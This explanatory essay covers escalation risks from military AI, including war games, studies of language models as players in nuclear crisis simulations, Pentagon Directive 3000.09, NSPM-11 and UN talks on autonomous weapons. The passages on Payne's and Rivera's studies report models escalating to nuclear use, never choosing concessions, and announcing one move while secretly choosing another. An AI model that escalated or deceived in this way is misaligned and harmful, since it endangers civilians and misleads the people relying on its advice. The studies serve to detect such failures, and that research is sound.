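Suppose two automated forces, A and B, return fire in proportion to what they receive. If A fires 0.8 rounds for each one it receives and B fires 1.2, each full exchange is 0.96 times the size of the last, and the shooting slowly dies down. If a software update raises B's ratio to 1.3, the multiplier becomes 1.04 and the shooting grows, although A has changed nothing. A could not have found this danger by testing its own system. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call such risks systemic because they can arise without any single AI system behaving badly.

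### The 2010 flash crash

Some writers call this kind of runaway fight a "flash war", a term that appears in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. They usually compare it to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of them within another twenty.

American regulators traced the fall to a fund that was selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and passed them back and forth among themselves. That raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they had before. Then the exchange's computer stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned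 and prices recovered. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

Automated forces can produce the same kind of feedback as automated trading, but it is harder to stop. An exchange sees every order and can halt all trading at once, whereas no one can see and halt both armies in a battle. If one side switches off its mortars for five seconds, the other can fire unopposed during that time. An exchange can also cancel trades the next day, but no one can undo the sinking of a ship. An enemy may also provoke an automated system deliberately.

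War has an advantage over trading because ships and aircraft take minutes or hours to move, so the comparison fits cyberattacks, jamming and missile defence better than it fits a naval blockade. Armies can also build a partial circuit breaker into their own software. If one side's software needed a person's approval for any reply above 30 rounds, the mortar duel would pause within three minutes, though the enemy might keep firing while that person decided.

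### RAND's game with machines on both sides

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020), published by the American research institute RAND, describes a war game set in a future East Asia. Human players represented countries that had handed many military tasks to AI and autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, recounts the game move by move.

China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States answered with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. The United States and Japan then held a large naval exercise with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched.

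China next followed its AI's instructions and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. This bewildered the American players, who saw no point in it. When the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. The allies sent out submarine hunters, and China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths in the game. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. China then declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

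The blockade confused the Americans because they were looking for a human purpose behind it. A leader who sends one ship to one port might be offering a way out or testing a reaction, but software may have chosen the move for reasons neither government could explain. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals of de-escalation. Players also used the autonomy settings to show resolve, which works poorly if the enemy can't see the setting or doesn't know what it means.

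The attacks on unmanned craft also caused a different misunderstanding. China may have seen them as low-risk because nobody died, but the allies eventually found them unacceptable.

RAND concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the war game. The move-by-move account is better evidence that misreading caused the escalation than that speed did, since people apparently had time to decide on the first step that killed anyone. This was also only one game, and other players might have acted differently.

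In RAND's war game, China relied heavily on machines to make decisions but put crews at risk, so errors were more likely and led to deaths. The United States and Japan mostly let people decide and put machines at risk. This made escalation less likely, but it left China to choose when to escalate.

### Language models as players

Later researchers replaced the human players with language models, which can play hundreds of games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of one model each governed an invented country for 14 turns. They chose among 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

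Each action had a score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping things as they were, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear attack. It would take 30 de-escalating actions to offset one nuclear attack. In the calm scenario, GPT-3.5's average score per country rose from about 10 to 26. None of the models significantly de-escalated during the games, and some scores rose by more than half in a single turn.

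GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 launched nuclear attacks in about 0.2 per cent of their actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. A version of GPT-4 without safety training launched nuclear attacks in about 7 per cent of its actions, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now outdated, but the difference between the two versions of GPT-4 suggests that training can greatly change how readily a model escalates.

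Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts for *Human vs. Machine: Behavioral Differences between Expert Humans and Language Models in Wargame Simulations*. The experts played in 48 teams, each advising an American president during a crisis near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for a new AI weapon. The president then used it regardless of their advice, and it misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game, with 80 simulated teams in each set-up.

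GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 roughly matched the experts on ten and GPT-4o on nine. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. After a restrained first move, 65 per cent of the human teams turned aggressive in the second, compared with 86 per cent of GPT-4o's teams.

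The models were poor at imitating a team. Their simulated advisers rarely disagreed, and describing all of them as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the decisions. The human experts' results are also somewhat concerning, because whether teams were told that the AI weapon was highly accurate or that it was not had no detectable effect on their recommendations.

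### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, 329 turns in all, as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model that it was an accident.

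At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every game against other models. When it faced defeat by a fixed turn, its median peak on Payne's scale, which ends at 1,000, rose from 175 to 900, and it won three-quarters of its games. Rivals that had learned to predict restraint failed to predict the change. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

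The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation's accidents escalated its already extreme choices. An army that tested GPT-5.2 without these accidents would have recorded no all-out attack by it.

As with the mortars, the outcome depended on the pair. These three games used the same scenario, a test of an alliance:

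| Players | Highest level reached | Turns |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude and Gemini | 850, threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575, tactical nuclear use | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 125, nuclear signalling | 40 |

Each pair played only one game, so chance may explain some of these results. Even so, a government that had tested its model only against a copy of itself could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

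### How much the design matters

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected to find similar results but at first did not. Their AI players, two nuclear powers with a border dispute, avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the goals of a game cause escalation more than the model's disposition does. By contrast, Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute escalation to training texts full of coercion and deterrence theory. League and Dawson admit that a few runs can't settle the question, especially because their players wrote their own moves while Payne's chose from a list.

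*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions, each asked five times. In the questions about crises, they chose a nuclear threat or attack in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, but an actual attack in under 2 per cent. Both rates are far below Payne's 95 per cent, but they are shares of single answers, while Payne's figure is a share of whole games in which either side could cross the nuclear threshold on any turn.

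The answers also varied between runs. All five runs produced the same answer to only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An officer who asked a question only once would not know whether the model would give the same answer again.

Seemingly minor details can also change the advice. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models decided the last round of a fixed crisis, and some recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that wording that stressed norms greatly reduced escalation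 in a simulated dispute over Greenland.

*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) informally tested whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 would destroy a missile battery when this would save 1,000 civilians on its own side and kill 1,000 on the enemy's. The model chose to strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 when they were Iranian. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. If both sides in a war used Sonnet 5.5, one might get much more aggressive advice than the other without either government knowing.

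These studies can't show how likely a real war is. The models faced no real consequences, the crises were invented, and a prompt that describes a leader as risk-tolerant encourages risky play. Newer models have replaced most of those tested. Most armies would use a language model to advise a commander, so its effect on the commander matters more than its own choice. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes other AI-run games in which stalemates and pauses were the most common endings, while all of Payne's games produced a winner.

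The disagreement between the studies is a reason for caution. A model that does not escalate in an open-ended test may do so when a commander gives it a deadline and an order to win, as real commanders do. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* for using these games to find such failures in AI advisers, but not to inform military planning without a safety case that others can audit.

### Why each side might drop human approval

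Two governments might both understand these dangers and delegate anyway. Suppose that a country that drops human approval gains 2 points by reacting faster than a rival that keeps it, while the slower rival loses 2. Accidental fighting costs each country 1 point if one side has dropped approval and 2 points if both have. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's:

| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
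|---|---:|---:|
| A keeps approval | 0, 0 | −3, +1 |
| A drops approval | +1, −3 | −2, −2 |

A does better by dropping approval whether B keeps it (1 instead of 0) or drops it (−2 instead of −3). The same is true for B, so both drop approval and lose 2 points, although they would each get 0 if both kept it.

With these accident costs, keeping approval is better for A whatever B does once the advantage of speed falls below 1 point. For example, if the advantage is half a point and B keeps approval, A gets 0 by keeping it and −0.5 by dropping it. If B drops approval, A gets −1.5 by keeping it and −2 by dropping it. Governments can reduce the advantage of speed by spreading out or protecting their forces, so that the side that fires second can still fight. But a government that underestimates the cost of accidents may still drop approval.

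A penalty for dropping approval, such as sanctions, would also work if it exceeded 1 point. If the penalty were 4 points, other countries would have to detect more than one violation in four. Violations are hard to detect because the setting is in the software and a missile looks the same whether or not a person approved its launch. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that there is no way yet to verify that an advanced model won't escalate catastrophically, so nobody could realistically enforce an agreement on such models.

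Halving the harm from accidents would reduce each side's loss from 2 points to 1, but both would still drop approval. Rules that help drones avoid each other could reduce that harm. Breaking Defense reported that, after a tabletop game run by two American institutes, experts wanted Washington to take the lead on such rules for uncrewed craft in the Pacific, even without China's agreement.

The numbers are invented. Real governments make this choice repeatedly, for many weapons, and can respond to what a rival does. Speed may also give less of an advantage than armies believe. In RAND's game, the side that relied on people lost the initiative, which is some evidence that the advantage exists, but one game can't show how large it is.

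### What Chinese military writers fear

Writers in China and the United States expect this pressure. According to CNAS (2021), an American think tank, Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans of "hyperwar". Both terms describe combat too fast for people to control. CNAS warns that people could then lose control of escalation and find it much harder to end a war.

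Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study based on Chinese-language sources, cites a Chinese army researcher, Chen Hanghui, who expected commanders would have to hand most decisions to machines because the human brain could not keep up. Bresnick's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict? PRC Scholars Think So* (2024) reports that Chinese scholars worry AI could cause conflicts to escalate.

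These are individual scholars' views, not orders to Chinese forces, and China has invested in AI despite such worries. Attacking an opponent's AI, as Chinese doctrine describes, could also make escalation harder to stop. In RAND's game, the American cyberattack on the carrier's link to Laoshi did little damage because the carrier was not very modern. A more automated ship that lost its link might also stop receiving orders to hold fire. A navy that expects such an attack may program its ships to keep fighting if they lose contact.

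### How automation could steady a crisis

Replacing crews with machines can give leaders a reason to hold back. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Restraint would have been harder if a crew had died.

Drones carry no crew, which makes them more tempting to shoot at, and the Chinese players in RAND's game did shoot at them. RAND also suggests that crewed systems may deter attacks better than unmanned ones, perhaps because an attacker knows that killing a crew will bring a stronger response. Unmanned systems may therefore reduce the deaths at each step of a crisis but make the first steps more common.

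AI could also strengthen deterrence by assessing threats faster and more accurately in a crisis, according to Hayden, Abel and colleagues (2020) of Sandia National Laboratories. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast says supporters argue that software can pick out threats and list options when a president has only minutes to decide. The speaker objects that automated systems failed several times during the Cold War, and people prevented disaster by pausing to think.

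In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported a handful of incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Software that detected a threat two minutes sooner could give an officer like Petrov two more minutes to question the warning, but a government that feared reacting more slowly than its enemy might use that time to fire sooner.

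## Rules on human judgment in autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so a government that fears being too slow can hand as much of an attack to software as its own rules allow. The best-known national rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It doesn't require a human in the loop, although a Pentagon official has described it as keeping one there. It also barely covers the kind of software that supplied targets in Iran. President Trump ordered a new version by September 2026, but none was public by early December.

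### How the directive sorts weapons

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without "further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator watches and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

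The 2012 definition, quoted by the research group FAS, ended with "a human operator". The 2023 version dropped the word "human", but this did not change the meaning because its glossary defines an operator as a person.

The meaning of "specific group" matters more. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. If an officer at the river picks out the twelve trucks in the column, drones that hunt those trucks are semi-autonomous. If the officer tells them to attack any military truck on the road, the drones are autonomous, even if they hit the same twelve.

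The category largely determines whether a weapon needs a special review by senior officials:

| System | Likely category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that homes in on a truck its operator marked | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Drone that attacks any military truck on a stretch of road | Autonomous weapon | Yes, twice |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles while the crew watches | Supervised autonomous weapon | No |
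| Software that ranks targets for an officer to approve | Not a weapon | No |

### Why it doesn't require a human in the loop

The directive's central rule requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out. A commander could exercise this judgment by deciding to send a weapon into a certain area for a certain time, without seeing the target.

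The rest of the text supports this reading. Much of it explains how the Pentagon can approve weapons that attack without further human action, which would be pointless if a person had to approve every attack.

Yet a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The official may have been describing current practice, or counting the person who launches the weapon as the operator. Either way, the Pentagon could stop asking people to approve individual attacks without breaking the directive.

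There are good reasons for flexible wording. A ship facing twenty missiles can't wait for someone to approve each shot. "Judgment" is also more demanding than "approval" in one respect, since an officer can approve a target with a click without exercising any judgment. But violations are hard to prove when a rule's key term is undefined.

Michael Horowitz, one of the two researchers behind the nine-country experiment on automation bias, ran the Pentagon office that updated the directive. In Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023), he said one aim of the update was for people inside and outside the Pentagon to understand the directive the same way. The official's statement to NOTUS three years later suggests that the update didn't fully achieve this.

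### Senior review and testing

Before formal development, an autonomous weapon normally needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before troops can use it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research.

Among other things, these officials must verify that the weapon will complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request more input from the operator. A drone that has lost its link can't request input, so it must break off. The officials also check that operators understand the system's limits and can switch its functions off, and that lawyers have reviewed the system.

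Supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships or unmanned vehicles are exempt from this review, but only if they target equipment such as missiles and drones, not people. Systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment are also exempt. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the review, though the general rule on human judgment still applies. Legislative text collected by ETO, a Georgetown University project, would require the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days and explain why it was granted.

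All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those exempt from senior review, must go through realistic tests against enemies who adapt. The tests must look for unexpected behaviour, like that of the drones that blocked each other in the OFFSET trials. Operators must also get "transparent feedback on system status". A screen that showed half-minute-old positions as current would presumably fail. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially.

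The directive sets no maximum error rate. It asks developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which it says doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. That is reasonable, since a weapon has to be able to attack to be useful, but the directive leaves officials to decide privately what is acceptable.

Outsiders can't check how strict those officials are or whether they have ever rejected a design. DefenseScoop (2023) spent months asking the Pentagon how it was carrying out the reviews and learned little. In June 2026, the outlet still found the department "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons had gone through the process (DefenseScoop, 2026).

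### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions or systems that are not weapons. Decision-support software such as Maven seems to belong in the last group, because it recommends targets and people send the weapons.

The boundary is a little blurred because, according to the Department of Defense, a semi-autonomous weapon may include functions that point out possible targets to an operator or rank targets already selected. Someone could argue that Maven performs these functions for the missiles it helps to direct, and is therefore part of a weapon. Maven would then need realistic testing, understandable screens and trained operators, but it still would not need senior review.

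The directive is therefore strictest about weapons that pick their own targets, even though such weapons are still rare. It is most lenient about software that can present a few officers with a thousand targets a day. The Pentagon's general AI principles do apply to such software, and they include auditable data sources and a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. But the directive has no procedure for checking whether software that isn't a weapon meets those principles.

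### The rewrite that Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. No new version is public, so outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or is withholding the text. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the new rules on military AI may never become public.

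The memorandum orders the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers", but also to make sure that their systems are reliable and controllable. It holds commanders accountable for lawful use. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum as part of a shift toward caution by an administration that had earlier placed few restrictions on AI companies.

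Senator Ruben Gallego took a different view, warning Defense Secretary Hegseth in a letter that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risk if it shortened testing or limited human judgment. Horowitz told NOTUS he was less worried about the update because he trusts the military to put reliability first.

Horowitz is probably right about failures that hurt the military itself, since no military wants a drone that attacks its own side. Militaries have less incentive to prevent failures when a weapon does what its users wanted but also kills civilians, or when a system looks reliable because nobody has counted its mistakes.

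NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". The definition doesn't mention understanding a problem, and it sets no time limit for correcting one. If thirty drones attacked the wrong convoy at night, and engineers found the fault in the logs and fixed it the next morning, the system would arguably meet the definition even though nobody could have saved the convoy. The Pentagon could close this gap by requiring in its new directive that people be able to correct a system before its effects become irreversible.

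### The Senate committee's bill

Congress could turn parts of the directive into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027. The committee's Republican majority accepted a section on autonomous weapons that mostly follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it later that month, and the House must also agree before it can become law.

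The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds some substance to it. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or terminate, and fail-safes that enable manual control
- give controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The effect of this would depend on how lawyers read it. Operators can't supervise or stop a drone that has no radio, like the one that hit Zaporizhzhia, so it would presumably break the rules. But a drone with a radio might technically comply even if the Pentagon expects the enemy to jam it within minutes. Congress could settle this by stating whether the means of stopping a weapon must work in the conditions where troops will use it.

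Records of the software's logic could have answered some of the open questions about Maven's part in the strike on the school in Minab. The draft might cover cases like this, because it deals with military AI as well as weapons. NOTUS reports that it would forbid using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment. But these records would not show how long an officer looked at a file, so the law should also require a log of the human review.

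The draft would also create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are the most valuable, because they are more common than disasters and people can learn from them before anyone dies. Before the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, for example, tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified the objects it detected. However, a repository works only if units report their mistakes, and officers may not report them if they expect to be punished.

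The draft bans the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not ban the use of AI for nuclear targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit. Under the draft, a president could therefore make the launch decision personally but rely on an AI system to identify targets, and perhaps to determine whether an attack was under way.

The draft bill relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to make sure that all these systems work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Since testers may need thousands of trials without a serious failure to show that such failures are rare, this cut could matter more than anything in the bill's wording.

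### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can also set limits on how armed forces use their AI. The Pentagon adopted a policy requiring AI vendors to allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March 2026 with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions, and Anthropic sued the Trump administration in March.

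NSPM-11 then made the Pentagon's position general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

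The Pentagon can reasonably argue that an army can't plan around a tool its supplier might switch off during a battle, and that elected officials in a democracy should decide which lawful weapons the military uses. The ban on unapproved changes could even improve safety, because an overnight update may invalidate months of testing.

On the other hand, a developer may know better than its customer where its model fails. "Any lawful use" is also a weak limit, because there is little law on autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. And if a vendor discovers a dangerous fault, waiting for approval could delay the repair.

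Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon's drive to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The term may not have covered Claude's best-known military use, in the Iran campaign, where it was used within Maven and people formally approved the targets. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would have allowed this use, as Directive 3000.09 did.

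### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Each armed service will also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

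The Pentagon wants its Autonomous Warfare Command to start work by 1 October 2027 and plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Congress must authorise such a command. According to the memo, dated 30 November, Hegseth can "delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation doesn't pass. The Senate committee's draft bill also calls for a command for robotics and autonomous systems, so the committee and the Pentagon may be close to agreement.

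*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" so that troops and engineers can adapt their machines quickly. This is a sensible lesson from Ukraine, where drone software changes every two weeks. But that pace means 26 versions a year, and under the current directive, any of them could need more testing or a new senior review. Somebody will have to decide which changes are substantial, and if the officers who want the update decide, they will be tempted to call most changes minor.

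One solution would be to approve a range of changes in advance. Reviewers could, for instance, let the command retrain a drone's software to recognise new camouflage, as long as the drone passed a fixed set of tests and the kinds of target, the area and the abort rules stayed the same. A change that let the drone attack people as well as vehicles would go back to the three senior officials.

### British, NATO and UN wording

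America's allies use similar phrases. Since 2022, British policy has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under that policy, involvement could mean setting the weapon's limits beforehand instead of supervising it in real time. NATO's 2021 AI principles include "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, wording that closely follows one of the Pentagon's AI principles.

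"Involvement" is arguably weaker than "judgment", because a person who enters coordinates from a list is involved in an attack but may not have judged anything. None of these texts requires a person to approve each attack. Allied armies could therefore agree on the principle and still find during a battle that one army's drones wait for approval while another's attack without it.

Attempts to agree on binding international rules have progressed slowly. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. They made the proposal ahead of a conference that *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026)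 lists for 16–20 November 2026.

The conference ran into Saturday the 21st and produced a weaker result than the binding 2026 agreement that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted. Countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

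Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, attributes the failure to Russia, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes it to both Russia and the United States. Under the consensus rule, one objection would have been enough to block agreement.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, as countries did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Neither Russia nor the United States joined that ban, and both would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons. A treaty without them might still make autonomous attacks less acceptable and the weapons harder to sell to other armies, but it would not have applied to the Russian drone that flew into Zaporizhzhia.

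### Treating the kill chain as a weapon

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the directive's definition to software. An autonomous weapon system would be any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. CSIS argues that the existing definition is already based on what a system does, but that people still apply it only to things that fly or explode.

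The CSIS definition would close a possible loophole by requiring senior review of the orchestrator itself. For example, an orchestrator might choose trucks from a video feed and send each drone the coordinates of one. The drone's maker can claim that the drone doesn't select anything because it only flies where it is told, and the orchestrator's maker can claim that its product is not a weapon. Each product might then avoid review, although together they find and kill people without anyone choosing a target.

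The change would not have helped in Minab, however. A person approved that strike, so Maven did not engage the target "without further intervention". Officers also approved Lavender's targets, even if they spent only 20 seconds on each name. The worst known cases involve software with an operator in the loop, while CSIS is mainly concerned with software that will soon act without one.

To cover those cases, the Pentagon would have to treat targeting software as at least a semi-autonomous weapon. This might have made a difference before the school strike. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated information, and training on the system's limits could have corrected that expectation. A realistic test with a few outdated sites on the target list could have shown whether Maven flagged them. Commanders might still have bypassed the warnings from other databases, as they reportedly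 did.

A broad definition could also cover too many programs. CSIS wants to include any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Taken literally, that could cover a program that schedules fuel deliveries for bombers. Three senior officials can't examine every such program, and if they tried, they could end up approving them as automatically as an officer with a thousand targets to approve. Limiting the rule to software that proposes, ranks or assigns targets would be more practical.

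Russia is already learning from combat, so CSIS wants the military to experiment with autonomy sooner, during training and exercises, and doesn't intend its proposal to slow that work. Such exercises would at least expose mistakes without anyone having to die.

### A five-second minimum

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defensive systems that must react immediately. ARI argues that an operator with less than a few seconds can only rubber-stamp the attack, and that the rule would make full autonomy an exception that someone has to justify.

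A number has advantages over the word "appropriate" because engineers can build it into software and an auditor can check it against the log. It would also prevent the most extreme designs, in which a person officially supervises but has no time to react.

But the operator in the ambulance example needed fourteen seconds to notice, understand and decide, so a five-second window would have closed about a third of the way through. At five seconds per target, one person could approve 720 targets an hour, or 17,280 in a day without a break, more than three times the highest daily rate reported for Maven.

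The rule would also need to account for the number of targets per person. If ten drones each give the same operator five seconds at the same moment, the operator has an average of half a second for each. What happens when the operator does nothing also matters. If the weapon attacks when time runs out, the operator is only on the loop.

It is hard to find a known case that the proposal would have changed. People reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, four times the proposed five-second minimum. Several people could have examined the site in Minab for much longer than that, but they had bad information. The drone in Zaporizhzhia had no link that would have let anyone use the five seconds to stop it. The best candidate is the American F/A-18 that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, if a launcher did fire the moment it became ready. A five-second countdown might have let someone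 stop the launch, but Patriot is the kind of defensive system that ARI would exempt.

ARI's other main proposal looks more useful. It would require developers to document a system's training data, suitable uses and known failures in a standard form before the Pentagon awards a contract. If a developer reported on the form that a targeting system did not check the age of its information, an officer would know to ask for a recent image before approving a strike.
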